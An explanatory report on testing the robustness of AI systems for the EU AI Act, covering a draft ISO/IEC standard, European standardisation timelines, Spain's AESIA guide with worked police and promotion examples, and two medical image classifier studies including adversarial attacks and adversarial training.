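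The right property to test depends on what the change in the input means. Rotating a photograph of a mole shouldn't affect the diagnosis, so the detector's answer should stay the same. If the mole itself has grown and become irregular, a detector that gives the same answer as before may be missing a cancer. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide which changes matter before an engineer can write the test.

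### Tasks from the first plan to retirement

The draft assigns robustness tasks to every stage of a system's life. The table applies them to the skin-cancer detector, with invented examples in the last column.

| Stage | Main tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Specify objectives, metrics and expected perturbations; set thresholds if possible | List the cameras and lighting in the intended clinics |
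| Design and development | Describe the data; adjust the domain; set thresholds for newly identified risks | Add blur after nurses send in unfocused pictures |
| Verification and validation | Test each part of the domain against its threshold | Test blur, dim light, and both together |
| Deployment | Check the effects of new hardware or software | Repeat the tests on a tablet that calculates less precisely |
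| Operation and monitoring | Regularly collect representative data and apply the same thresholds | Test recent pictures every three months |
| Re-evaluation | Repeat the earlier assessments; document changes in the network and the domain | Check whether the clinics now see older patients |
| Retirement | Make a final assessment | Give the results to the team building a replacement |

The draft combines two ways of finding perturbations. At inception, the team works top-down, dividing the intended environment into conditions such as weather, lighting and road surface. Later it also works bottom-up, using observed failures to improve its description of the domain. Both are necessary because planners may not think of problems such as unfocused pictures, and a team that relied on failures alone would learn about some dangers only after they had hurt someone.

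Wherever possible, the team has to measure each perturbation separately, so that it knows which one caused a drop in performance, and then test meaningful combinations. The draft leaves the team to decide which combinations are meaningful. Ten perturbations give 45 possible pairs, without counting different levels of severity.

The monitoring requirement goes beyond many of the earlier guidelines, since the team must reuse the validation thresholds instead of judging each new result afresh. How often the team runs these checks depends on the risk. If the network continues to learn after release, the team must test it on the old and the new data, because a detector can improve on pictures from a new camera while getting worse on those from the old one.

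### Setting the threshold before the test

Under the draft, as under Article 9 of the AI Act, a team has to determine the threshold before the assessment.

The threshold should reflect the task, the domain, the specific use and its context, along with existing knowledge and good practice. ISO/IEC provides neither a number nor a formula for deriving one from these considerations. A team that sets no threshold at inception has to set one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". That is sensible if the baseline covers only normal conditions, since the team must know the starting point to choose a maximum drop in performance. But if the team has already tried the system on noisy data, it can set a threshold that it knows the system will meet.

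With some methods in the draft, a team can set a threshold for a drop in performance, for the share of direct tests that a system fails, or for the estimated probability that it violates a property. Two other methods are suitable only for comparing models. One estimates the smallest input change that could alter a network's decision, and the other measures how simple the shape of the network's outputs is. A good score on either doesn't show that a model is robust enough for a clinic.

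The draft also suggests treating low entropy, which roughly means high confidence, as a sign of robustness. Relying on this measure alone is risky, because it would have made the overconfident sign classifier look robust in heavy rain.

#### A drop in accuracy

Suppose a team tests its skin-cancer detector on equal numbers of melanomas and harmless moles, so that accuracy isn't misleading in the way it would be for a rare disease. Before testing, the team decides that accuracy may fall by less than five percentage points. The invented results are:

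| Conditions | Accuracy | Drop | Result with a five-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal data | 94% | – | – |
| Same pictures with camera noise | 90% | 4 points | Pass |
| Pictures from a new clinic | 83% | 11 points | Fail |

The detector is robust to this level of noise but not to the move to the new clinic.

The two tests also use different kinds of data. For the noise test, the team has pairs of inputs that differ only in the condition under test, which the draft calls *instance-level contrastive data*. Since nothing else has changed, the noise must have caused the drop. For the new clinic, the team has two separate sets of pictures, or *set-level contrastive data*. The cameras, the patients and the people taking the photographs all differ, so the team can't tell why accuracy is eleven points lower there.

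The team could now retrain the detector on pictures from more clinics, or exclude clinics like this one from the domain of use. It could also build a check that recognises unfamiliar pictures and passes them to a dermatologist. The draft allows this last approach because robustness can come from organisational measures as well as from the model, but the team then has to test how well the check detects unfamiliar pictures. The rule on thresholds doesn't allow the team to raise the limit to twelve points and report a pass.

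#### A failure rate and the number of tests

A measured failure rate is an estimate, and a small test can make a system look better than it is. Suppose a team rotates pictures slightly and counts a failure whenever a detector changes its answer. If the limit is 4% and the detector fails in 3% of the tests, how confident the team can be that the true rate is within the limit depends on how many tests it ran.

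A common way to express the uncertainty is a one-sided 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were higher than this bound, a result as good as the one observed would be unlikely, occurring less than one time in twenty. For a measured failure rate p and n independent tests, an approximate formula is:

upper bound ≈ p + 1.645 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Six failures in 200 tests give an upper bound of about 5.0% on the true failure rate, so the true rate could easily be above the 4% limit. Thirty failures in 1,000 tests give a bound of about 3.9%, just below the limit.

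The formula slightly understates the upper bound on the failure rate when failures are this rare. An exact calculation puts the bound at about 5.8% for 200 tests and 4.05% for 1,000, so even 1,000 tests do not quite rule out a failure rate above 4% at this level of confidence. With 1,200 tests and the same share of failures, the exact bound is about 3.9%. A team that needs to be strict should therefore also choose the calculation method beforehand.

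A detector with a true failure rate of 5%, which is too high, would by luck show a failure rate below 4% in about 20% of tests with 200 pictures, but in only about 6% of tests with 1,000.

Despite this, the draft's rule for direct tests compares only the measured failure rate with the threshold, so a rate of 3% would pass with either 200 tests or 100. Part 1 is better because it calls for an appropriate statistical test before the team decides whether the model is robust enough. A careful team would set the threshold, the number of tests and the level of confidence it needs in advance. It also has to make sure that the tests are independent, because a thousand rotated versions of fifty photographs reveal much less about new patients than a thousand photographs of different people.

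### The changing number of the European standard

JTC 21 originally planned to cover robustness in prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), Part 2 of a series called the *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN, the German standards body, lists the draft's subject as accuracy and robustness and its starting date as 15 May 2025 on its project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*. A comment period on the draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025).

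The committee then seems to have divided the series into smaller parts. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* (2025) shows that Part 1 had covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. By May 2026 it covered only logging, and the committee sent it to national standards bodies for comments as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026). Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet from July, lists transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3, with no part on accuracy or robustness.

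Accuracy has since become Part 4, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a listing on the standards-tracking website StandICT.eu. Robustness is now Part 5, and DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the project. DIN's page for Part 5 includes a planned German number but no draft text. The robustness standard therefore appears to be at an early stage, although an earlier version of its content went out for comments as half of the old Part 2.

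The renumbering has caused some confusion. A DIN page still titles Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness", although the summary below is about transparency. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, also refers to the old Part 2 as the main robustness standard in preparation, so a provider who follows that reference may end up with a document about transparency.

The split could still improve the content. In the combined part, robustness might have become little more than accuracy measured several times under different conditions. A separate part leaves more room for questions that don't arise when measuring accuracy, such as which perturbations to test and what should happen when the system leaves its domain. The disadvantage is the delay, since the standards supporting the Act were originally due by 30 April 2025. The Luxembourg data sheet shows that European standards bodies have published one on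 quality management systems, so companies can already follow a European standard for organising their compliance work while they wait for one on measuring robustness.

### General or sector-specific standards

The old Part 2 was to contain general requirements and a method for adapting them to particular uses. Such requirements are called *horizontal* because they apply across all sectors, while *vertical* standards apply to one sector, such as healthcare. People disagree about how much horizontal standards can specify, and this disagreement matters greatly for robustness.

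Tamponi and colleagues argue that horizontal standards alone would leave providers to make arbitrary choices. The relevant perturbations depend on the use, the data and the type of model. Images can be blurred or noisy, while text can contain typing errors or unusual phrasing, so each needs its own tests. A standard that covers all of these can't be specific about any of them. Providers would have to interpret it, and some would comply only superficially. Tamponi and colleagues also point out that one criterion for assessing harmonised standards is that the mandatory parts leave no room for arbitrary choices.

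They do not want to abolish general standards. They propose several layers:

- horizontal standards would define the terms and shared principles;
- standards for each domain would identify the risks that matter there;
- a *taxonomy of perturbations* would list the possible changes in each domain, with their causes and ways of reducing their effects;
- a regularly updated repository would collect tests, benchmarks and the experience of providers.

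For a skin-cancer detector, the healthcare layer might list differences between cameras and between groups of patients. The repository could then describe how other providers had tested for these differences. The standards bodies would maintain the repository, but providers could propose new methods without waiting years for a revised standard.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) favours a more general approach. Tamponi and colleagues report that it recommends a few horizontal requirements, with additions for individual sectors only where strictly necessary. It also expects the horizontal requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough for providers to apply them to specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues think requirements can hardly be both that general and that prescriptive, but they accept that general standards are more efficient to develop and maintain. With general standards,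 a company that sells the same image-recognition model to hospitals and factories also avoids having to work with several sets of rules.

The Commission's formal request for the standards gives some support to both sides. The Commission asked for standards on risks common to AI systems, with specifications for particular domains where relevant. It also asked that, where the standards can't cover every use, they at least offer a range of technical options and guidance on applying them.

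Tamponi and colleagues predicted that Part 3 would probably not be specific enough, and the draft, which appeared shortly afterwards, largely confirms this. It covers only neural networks. It gives examples from medicine, speech and driving, but lists no perturbations that providers in these fields must test. Two companies selling skin-cancer detectors to the same clinics could set limits of five and twelve points, and both could conform if they documented their reasons.

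But the draft also shows that a general standard can do more than Tamponi and colleagues suggest. A provider who follows it has to describe the domain, choose a property, justify a threshold and keep to it. Twelve points may still be a poor choice, but a hospital or an authority can see it and object. This is an improvement on the assessment list, where the same company could have just answered yes.

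Sector standards would help most with the choice of perturbations. Makers of skin-cancer detectors all face similar differences in cameras and lighting, so it makes little sense for each to compile its own list. Thresholds are harder to standardise because systems within a sector also differ. Tamponi and colleagues' comparison of two medical image classifiers shows that even these can need quite different tests. The right threshold also depends on what the detector is used for, so a single number for healthcare would be too general, as would a single number for all AI.

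Providers of recruitment software and other systems listed in Annex III have to comply from December 2027. A full set of sector standards is unlikely to be ready by then, because work on the general robustness standard restarted only in August 2026. The repository could start sooner, since it would offer recommendations instead of requirements. But it needs an editor who is willing to reject weak methods, because providers have an interest in sharing tests that their own systems pass.

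## Spain's robustness guide: step-by-step instructions for providers

Providers who don't want to wait for the harmonised European standards can use a guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, dated 10 December 2025. It covers only the robustness of high-risk systems and contains a test procedure, two worked examples and task lists for the companies that make and use these systems. AESIA (2025) offers the guide as non-binding support until the standards exist, so following it creates no presumption of compliance.

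### Origin in the Spanish sandbox

The robustness guide is one of 16 documents that came out of Spain's *regulatory sandbox*, a programme in which companies prepare AI systems for the market with advice from the authorities. AESIA's *Guía práctica y ejemplos para entender el Reglamento de IA* (2025), another of the 16, describes how the organisers chose 12 high-risk systems from 41 proposals. Work with the companies began in April 2025, and a group of 40 outside experts joined in June. The companies used earlier versions of the guides, which the organisers had already written.

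AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025) reports that the companies went through simulated conformity assessments, which covered robustness and error rates among other things, but it gives no results for the 12 systems. AESIA's *Checklist manual for requirements guidelines* (2025) describes the sandbox as a "theoretical testing environment" that focused on training, support and advice. So there is some evidence that companies could work with the guide, but none that it made their systems more robust.

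AESIA promised to update the guide once the EU approved the amendment to the AI Act. The Council of the EU gave final approval on 29 June 2026 (Aquí Europa, *La UE aprueba definitivamente el paquete de simplificación de la normativa*, 2026), but no revised version seems to have appeared by early December. The test procedure doesn't depend on the dates that the amendment changed.

### Six steps from objective to decision

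AESIA sets out the following procedure:

1. Set robustness objectives and choose metrics for them. The team asks how robust the system needs to be, and in which respects.
2. Plan experiments, using statistical, formal or empirical methods or a combination.
3. Run the experiments and record the datasets, outputs and results.
4. Analyse the results against the chosen metrics.
5. Interpret the results across all the experiments, both together and over time.
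6. Decide whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, return to the step that can fix the problem and repeat.

Analysis and interpretation can lead to different conclusions. Suppose small changes to the input alter 3% of a system's answers, and the limit is 4%. The system passes the analysis. But if the figure was 1% two versions ago and 2% in the last version, the system is getting worse, and the team should find out why before the next release.

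The instruction to repeat needs more care than AESIA gives it. The listed remedies are to add objectives, metrics or "other measures", rethink the experiments, change how the team collects data, or correct the analysis. Most of these change the test and leave the system as it was. That is legitimate if the test was unrealistic, but a team that keeps testing until it gets a pass may get one by luck. Take the skin-cancer detector with a true failure rate of 5%, which had about a 20% chance of meeting a 4% limit in a test on 200 pictures. If the team tests it five times on fresh pictures without improving it, the chance of at least one pass is

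1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

A team can guard against this by setting aside some data for a single final test. The records from step 3 also help, because an authority that sees four failures before the pass can ask what changed.

AESIA's guide is not entirely clear about when to set thresholds. It puts this in the first step, but a note in one of the examples allows developers to choose some threshold values during development. The note may refer to the score above which a model recommends someone for promotion, and developers often adjust such cut-offs as they work. If it refers to the pass mark for a robustness test, it conflicts with Article 9 of the AI Act, so it is safer to set the pass mark in advance.

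### A detector of false police reports

Both of AESIA's examples are hypothetical. In one, a system estimates the probability that a report filed at a police station is false, based on the text that the citizen or an officer entered. It would be high-risk because it would help the police judge the reliability of evidence.

AESIA's risk analysis identifies a risk that particular words could change the classification. The more serious error is to mark a true report as false, because the police may then not deal with it properly. To check how wording affects the classification, the team takes equal numbers of true and false reports and a large general list of Spanish words. It then changes 5% of the words in each report at random (ten words in a 200-word report) and compares the system's output for the original and altered versions. AESIA calls this a sensitivity test, although under the ISO/IEC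 draft it would be a stability test.

AESIA doesn't specify how many versions to make of each report, what counts as a different output, or how many differences are acceptable. It also doesn't apply the distinction between the two errors to the test. Suppose a team tests 500 true and 500 false reports, with one altered version of each, and the classification changes in 40 cases, or 4%. In 35 of these, the system makes the dangerous change from true to false, which affects 7% of the true reports. The opposite change affects 1% of the false ones. The system would pass a 5% limit on the overall rate but fail a separate 2% limit for true reports. A team that reports only the overall rate could therefore miss the error AESIA is most concerned about.

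#### Whether random words are a realistic change

Random changes take little effort, need no new data and can expose a system that depends on single words, which is the risk AESIA identified. But they don't resemble the differences between real reports. Random replacement might produce "the man stole my Thursday", which no victim would write. Two real reports of the same robbery might differ because one victim is writing in a second language, or is in shock and leaves out the time, or because an officer has summarised the story in police jargon. Such differences affect many words at once and follow patterns. A detector could be unaffected by random words and still rate a report as more truthful because it contains an officer's stock phrases.

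The test can also count a correct response as a failure. If the random change removes the word "not" or replaces "knife" with "newspaper", the meaning of the report changes, and a different score may be justified.

A more realistic test would compare the scores for two officers' write-ups of the same spoken statement. This takes more work, so a provider could use it on a small sample and keep the random changes for the full set. Elsewhere in the guide, AESIA mentions TextAttack, a software library that generates altered texts designed to mislead a language model. These would be a harder test than the random changes, but AESIA doesn't use them in the example.

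#### The word-frequency check

AESIA adds another check for the same detector. The team picks a control group of true and false reports, lists words associated with each kind, and counts how often they occur in each report. From these counts, the team builds a function that gives the exact answer for every report in the control group. The team then compares the function's answers with the detector's for reports inside and outside that group.

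AESIA classifies this as a formal method, but it proves nothing about a range of inputs. Outside the control group, the function is only another classifier, so if it disagrees with the detector, the team doesn't know which is wrong. Agreement can also be misleading, because a detector that relies on keywords will tend to agree with a function built from keywords. The check could therefore favor detectors with the fault that the random changes are meant to find.

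### A system that recommends promotions

The other example is a system that scores employees for promotion and helps determine their pay in the new job. Like recruitment software, it does not have to meet the AI Act's robustness requirements until December 2027.

The design team chooses four properties: reliability, stability, sensitivity and relevance. It leaves out reachability, which makes sense for a system that doesn't take a series of actions. It sets a threshold for each property and prepares separate validation data for each, which it keeps out of training. It also assesses a control group on all four. Because the team can't find a suitable formal method, it combines statistical and empirical ones. It stores the experiments with the model versions in its version control system, so anyone can later trace a result to the version that produced it.

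The team uses two metrics for the analysis. *AUC*, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that the system scores a randomly chosen suitable employee above a randomly chosen unsuitable one. *Lift* compares the system's choices with random selection. If 10% of all employees are suitable, but 30% of the system's top-ranked employees are suitable, the lift is 3.

Like many others in the guide's annex, both metrics measure how good a ranking is. They help assess robustness only if the team calculates them before and after a change in the data, and even then they can miss changes that matter to employees. Suppose a company has 100 employees, of whom ten are suitable, and the system ranks those ten at the top. The AUC is 1, the highest possible value, and the lift for the top ten is 10. If a small change, such as rounding everyone's years of service, reshuffles the top ten, neither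 metric changes, but with only three vacancies, three different people may get the jobs. A provider should therefore also measure how far each person's rank shifts. AESIA warns that AUC can be unsuitable when one group is much smaller than the other, which is likely with promotions, but still uses it in the example.

#### Missing information and slow computers

The promotion system collects data from several sources, and some employees may have incomplete records through no fault of their own. AESIA treats this as a robustness problem and proposes two measures. The system alerts staff to every employee whose record contains less information than average, so that they can fill the gaps. It also estimates the missing information from employees with complete records and uses these estimates to produce an alternative ranking.

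The alert compares employees with each other, so it can miss a fault that affects everyone. If the link to the training database breaks and all employees lose their course certificates, nobody falls below the average as a result. A fixed list of required information would catch this. The estimates also need testing, which the provider could do by deleting known information from complete records, letting the system estimate it, and checking how far people move in the ranking. Someone who missed an appraisal because of parental leave may not resemble the colleagues whose data was used for the estimate.

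The provider also sells a version that companies install on their own computers. AESIA has the provider measure how long each evaluation takes and how many the system can complete per second, because an employee could lose a place in the ranking if their score arrives late. The provider sets minimum performance levels for both, tests the system against them before each release and tells customers what hardware they need. This is reasonable, but waiting to publish the ranking until everyone has a score would be simpler and fairer.

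### Backups, safe failure and monitoring

For redundancy, AESIA recommends automatically backing up data, models and logs in more than one place and having tools to restore them. The police detector runs in several data centres so that a fault in one doesn't interrupt the service, and it adds capacity when demand rises. Before distributing an update, the provider runs automatic tests, including an accuracy test.

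These measures keep the service available, but they don't protect anyone from a wrong answer. Every data centre runs the same model, so if one copy misclassifies a report, the others will too. A backup for that kind of error has to work differently from the model, and the obvious candidate is an officer who handles the report without seeing a score.

AESIA's advice on safe failure is more useful here. When robustness is compromised, the system should alert the people responsible and shut down if nobody responds within a time considered safe. People should be able to intervene at any time. AESIA also says that preventing the most tragic failures is easier than making sure that everything always works, an idea it borrows from "suffering-focused AI safety", which is concerned with the worst possible outcomes of advanced AI. The idea suits more ordinary systems too, although AESIA doesn't apply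 it to either example. For the police detector, the outcome to prevent is a neglected victim, so a failing system should pass every report to an officer as if it were true.

Shutting down is not always safe. An insulin pump, which AESIA uses as an example elsewhere, could harm a patient by stopping. Its provider would need a fallback such as a fixed dose that a doctor has approved.

Once a system is in use, AESIA wants providers to monitor performance statistics, the distribution of the data and changes in how the customer uses the system. Feedback should show whether the deployer is misusing the system, the system is too inflexible for the deployer's needs, or the system makes wrong assumptions about the deployer. The distinction affects the remedy. If officers paste in short summaries instead of full statements, clearer instructions may be enough, and retraining the model may be the wrong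 response. The provider should also log each problem with its cause, the fix, whether the fix is permanent and how well it worked. For new versions, AESIA suggests a *canary deployment*, in which a small share of users receives the update first.

### Systems that keep learning

AESIA also applies its advice on continued learning to systems that the provider only retrains occasionally. This is sensible because a new version can lose abilities in either case.

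In *data drift*, the inputs change. If X stands for the inputs and t₁ and t₂ for two points in time, then

P(X) at t₁ ≠ P(X) at t₂

For the police detector, this could happen when a new kind of online fraud brings in reports unlike any in the training data. In *model drift*, which engineers often call concept drift, the correct answer Y for a given input X changes, and so P(Y|X) changes. Suppose people often invented a certain story about a stolen phone to claim insurance, and then thieves start stealing phones in just that way. The same story is now more likely to be true. AESIA also lists the systematic error that arises when a model is too simple, but this is not really degradation, because such a model is inadequate from the first day.

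The police may not learn for months, if ever, whether a report was true. For such cases AESIA suggests estimating performance from the model's own confidence. Roughly speaking, a model that is 90% confident on average is assumed to be right 90% of the time. This can reveal some data drift if the confidence is well calibrated. It can't reveal model drift, which would show up only in a check against real outcomes, because the model gives the stolen-phone story the same confidence as before.

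Retraining can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses what it learned earlier as it learns new material. AESIA recommends tracking this with backward transfer, a metric that normally measures how new learning affects performance on older tasks. The guide's glossary swaps the definitions of backward and forward transfer, so a provider who relied on it could measure the wrong thing.

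#### How the detector could hide its own mistakes

In the police example, the provider assumes that drift will happen. Officers can record the true outcome whenever the system is wrong, and it makes an anonymised copy of the case for future training.

This could create the kind of feedback loop that the AI Act tells providers to prevent. Officers may discover that a report marked true is false, because they investigate it, but if they don't investigate a true report marked false, nobody learns of the mistake. The new training data would contain many examples of the first mistake and few of the second, which is more serious, and the retrained detector could become more suspicious of honest victims. AESIA quotes the rule on feedback loops, but most of its techniques address drift and forgetting. One remedy would be for officers to investigate a random sample of the reports marked false, without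 knowing the score, and record the outcome whether or not the system was right.

### What the provider and the deployer each do

AESIA assigns most of the work to the provider but also expects a good deal from the deployer, such as a police force or an employer.

| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Chooses them, sets minimum values and runs the tests | Learns to interpret them |
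| Monitoring | Builds dashboards and alerts into the system | Watches them and reports errors or decline |
| Failure | Supplies backups, safe-failure mechanisms and recovery tools | Has staff who know how to use them |
| Installation | States the hardware the system needs | Follows the instructions exactly |
| Broken guarantees | Fixes the system, or corrects the documents and notifies deployers | Acts according to the guidance on supervision |
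| Past failures | Keeps a public database of lessons learned | Studies cases similar to its own |

The English translation is unreliable in places. For example, the sentence on what happens when a system no longer meets its guaranteed minimum is missing several words. In the Spanish original, AESIA (2025) states that the provider must give the deployer a way to call for human supervision, whether the decline is temporary or lasting.

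The deployer's list goes well beyond the duties that AESIA summarises from the Act, which are to assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs, report risks and serious incidents, and stop using it if necessary. Under the robustness guide, deployers should also be familiar with statistics that compare the system with other state-of-the-art models. A personnel department is unlikely to have anyone who can do this, and AESIA accepts that the expert who receives the information may know nothing about AI. Providers could help by translating the metrics into instructions such as "If more than 20 records are incomplete, do not use the ranking", which are easier to follow than a dashboard of AUC values.

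### Records and self-assessment

The provider's technical documentation should explain how to obtain and interpret each robustness metric, and state the minimum acceptable values. It should also give the permitted ranges of inputs, outputs and adjustable settings, with estimates of speed. Where robustness conflicts with another aim, such as privacy, the provider should record which trade-offs it has tested and what it can guarantee. The provider should update all of this after retraining, a relevant change to the model or a change in the conditions of use.

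AESIA's advice on certifying robustness is weaker. The agency suggests considering the Hippocratic License and the RAIL licences, but these restrict what people may do with software, and a provider could adopt either one without testing robustness.

For self-assessment, the guide refers providers to a separate tool, a set of Excel files covering 12 requirements, including robustness, with one file for each. Providers rate how difficult each recommended measure would be to apply and how much progress they have made on it. The file then fills in what remains to be done, as a table in AESIA's *Manual de checklist de guías de requisitos* (2025) shows.

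| State of the measure | What the tool recommends |
|---|---|
| Not implemented, and not documented or only partly documented | Document and implement |
| Documented, but not implemented or only partly implemented | Implement |
| Documented and implemented | Nothing further |
| Implemented, but not documented or only partly documented | Document |
| Not necessary for this system | Nothing further |

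This improves on the yes-or-no questions of the EU's assessment list, because a provider has to separate what it has done from what it has written down. Providers can also propose their own measures, which the government's digital secretariat evaluated during the sandbox. But the rating does not depend on any test result. If a provider tests the police detector with random word changes, finds that 30% of the classifications change and documents this, it can still rate the measure as documented and implemented. It can also declare a measure unnecessary, and the tool requires only the two ratings for each measure.

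### Who should set the threshold

In its checklist manual, AESIA expects the European standards to describe what providers must do, while its own guides describe how to do it. The robustness guide does this fairly well for planning, recording and monitoring, but it gives little help in deciding how robust a system needs to be. The only number in the test of the police detector is the 5% of words to change, which sets the size of the disturbance. The test has no figure for how large an effect the team may accept. In the promotion example, the design team sets all the thresholds, and AESIA gives no values or reasons for them.

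The AI Act also leaves the number open, for good reasons, but leaving it to the design team alone is harder to defend. The harm from a misclassified report depends on what the police do next. If an officer reads every report in full and uses the score only to decide which to read first, a true report marked false may wait an extra day. If the police close reports with a low score, the victim may never get help. The provider can measure how often the classification changes, but only the police know how they will use the score.

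AESIA already recommends that providers talk to different stakeholders before development and form committees of experts with different backgrounds, or company-wide working groups in small firms, to look for design faults that could have unintended consequences. These groups could also discuss the threshold with a police officer and someone who supports victims. The provider could then write the agreed limit into the instructions, along with the use it assumes. If a police force later starts closing reports based on the score, the old limit no longer applies, and both the provider and the police can use the instructions to show this.

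## Two medical image classifiers that need different robustness tests

AESIA's police detector and promotion system are hypothetical, but Tamponi and colleagues compare two classifiers that researchers built and tested. One analyses microscope slides of kidney cancer, and the other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Both are *convolutional neural networks* (CNNs), which recognise images by combining small local patterns, such as edges, into larger ones. To test robustness, the kidney team altered its images to make the network err, while the tuberculosis team switched to X-rays from another country.

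The experiments date from 2022 and 2018, so they are more useful as examples of method than as evidence about current products. Both teams used AUROC (called AUC in AESIA's promotion example), which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

### Kidney cancer slides under attack

In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet, a CNN, to tell apart the three main subtypes of renal cell carcinoma, a kidney cancer. Every patient in the data had this cancer, so the network only had to name the subtype, although Tamponi and colleagues describe the task as detecting the cancer. The training slides came from 897 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and the test slides came from 249 patients in Aachen, Germany.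 The team cut the slides into small tiles and averaged the network's predictions over 100 tiles per slide. The AUROC on the unaltered Aachen slides was 0.960.

The main attack adds faint noise to each tile, calculated from the network's parameters to push its answer towards a wrong subtype. At three increasing attack strengths, the AUROC fell to 0.919, 0.749 and 0.429. A doctor began to notice the noise only at more than a hundred times the highest of these strengths, though this check involved one observer and three tiles.

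An AUROC of 0.429 is worse than guessing. A second network, which distinguished two types of stomach cancer, did even worse. Its AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.380, 0.029 and 0.000 as the attacks got stronger, so under the strongest attack it ranked every pair of cases, one of each type, the wrong way round. An attack can make a network consistently wrong, whereas blur would normally push it towards guessing.

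Keeping a classifier's parameters secret makes attacks harder, but relying on secrecy alone would be unwise. On a sample of 450 kidney tiles, the main attack, which used the parameters, succeeded 50% of the time at the highest strength, while an attack that worked without them succeeded 24% of the time.

### Tuberculosis X-rays from another country

Sathitratanacheewin and Pongpirul (2018), in *Deep Learning for Automated Classification of Tuberculosis-Related Chest X-Ray*, used 662 X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, about half of them showing tuberculosis. They trained a CNN called Inception V3 on 75% of the images, used 15% for validation and kept 10% for testing. They then tested it on 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

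The AUROC was 0.985 on the Shenzhen training images, 0.850 on the Shenzhen test images and 0.705 on the US images. The difference between the two Shenzhen scores concerns generalisation, because all of those images came from the same hospital. The further drop of 0.145 on the US images concerns robustness, but it is imprecise because the Shenzhen test set contained only about 66 images. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.76 to 0.94 for the score of 0.850, so the true drop could be from about 0.05 to 0.24.

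The labels are a more serious problem. The US dataset had no label for tuberculosis, so the researchers counted an X-ray as positive if it showed any of 14 chest abnormalities, such as pneumonia, a hernia or an enlarged heart.

 

A perfect tuberculosis detector could have scored close to 0.5 on this test, because it would correctly give a negative result for a hernia, which is labelled positive here. The fall to 0.705 therefore combines the effects of a new population, new equipment and a different definition of a positive case.

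The researchers also applied a fixed threshold, at which the network had found 72% of tuberculosis cases in Shenzhen and correctly cleared 82% of healthy people. At that threshold, it classified 36.5% of the abnormal US X-rays as tuberculosis. The researchers suggest that this may be overdiagnosis, since other lung diseases can look similar. That is plausible because tuberculosis is rare in the US, which is why large American X-ray collections leave it out, as *CheXpedition* (2020) explains. But the number of false positives is unknown because the US X-rays have no tuberculosis labels.

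*Deep Feature Learning from a Hospital-Scale Chest X-ray Dataset* (2019) describes a cleaner test, in which the networks were also trained on the Shenzhen images but the 138 US test images had tuberculosis labels. A network pretrained on everyday photographs scored 0.846, while two pretrained on other chest X-rays scored 0.952 and 0.928. The changed label may therefore explain much of the fall to 0.705, although the networks and the US patients also differed.

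Sathitratanacheewin and Pongpirul still deserve credit for testing on data from a different source. *Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays* cites a review in which 80% of published work on diagnosing tuberculosis from X-rays either reused the training databases for testing or did not discuss the test databases.

### What one test reveals about the other

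| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Slides from 897 patients | 75% of 662 X-rays from Shenzhen |
| Model | ResNet | Inception V3 |
| Change tested | Deliberate noise at three strengths | US X-rays with different labels |
| AUROC before | 0.960 | 0.850 |
| AUROC after | 0.919, 0.749 and 0.429 | 0.705 |

The attack test isolates the cause of the drop in performance because it compares each image with an altered copy. The test on US X-rays can't do this, but its result is closer to ordinary use. Nobody chose the US images to mislead the network, whereas the attack searches for the most damaging small change.

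A network can perform well on new data and still be vulnerable to attack. The kidney network scored 0.960 on slides from a hospital that had supplied none of its training data, but the strongest attack reduced its score on the same patients to 0.429. Resistance to attack also does not guarantee good performance when images change naturally. The sign classifier trained to withstand adversarial changes did slightly worse in the heaviest rain than the version trained only on clean images.

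Tamponi and colleagues conclude that pathology systems need tests against attacks, while the X-ray model needs tests for differences between populations. This conclusion relies too heavily on what each team studied. Kidney slides also come from different laboratories and scanners, and someone with access to a hospital's image files could alter X-rays as well. Both classifiers need both kinds of test, but the details and priorities differ. The kidney tests should include changes in tissue staining, which doesn't exist in X-rays, and the tuberculosis tests should include patients with milder disease than those in a hospital's records.

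Suppose a supplier calls a kidney classifier "robust" because it resists attacks, and a hospital buys it believing it will work with a new scanner. The supplier's claim is true in one sense, but resisting attacks doesn't mean the classifier will work with the scanner, which is the hospital's main concern. The hospital needs the supplier to specify what stays stable, under which changes, over what range and within what tolerance. It also needs separate results for attacks and for new equipment, which the AI Act places under cybersecurity and robustness respectively.

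### The cost of resisting attacks

The usual defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers add an attacker's noise to the training images but keep the correct labels, so that the network learns to ignore the noise. This can reduce accuracy on normal images. A common explanation is that some faint patterns help with classification but are easy for an attacker to change, so a network that learns to ignore them loses useful information.

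Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off.

| Network | Normal images, before → after training | Strongest attack, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney CNN | 0.960 → 0.954 | 0.429 → 0.932 |
| Stomach CNN | 0.782 → 0.754 | 0.000 → 0.595 |
| Kidney vision transformer | 0.958 → 0.938 | 0.827 → 0.906 |

The kidney CNN's performance dropped by 0.006, which is less than the typical variation between training runs. The stomach CNN's performance dropped more, and it still performed poorly under attack.

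Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is. As a rough calculation, suppose a hospital weights normal use and the strongest attack by their probabilities. Training the kidney CNN costs 0.006 in normal use and gains 0.503 under attack, so it pays off if the chance of an attack exceeds

0.006 ÷ (0.006 + 0.503) ≈ 1.2%

The corresponding figure is about 4.5% for the stomach CNN and 20% for the vision transformer. These percentages weight every point of AUROC equally, which a hospital might not, but they show why the same defence can be a good choice for one model and a poor one for another.

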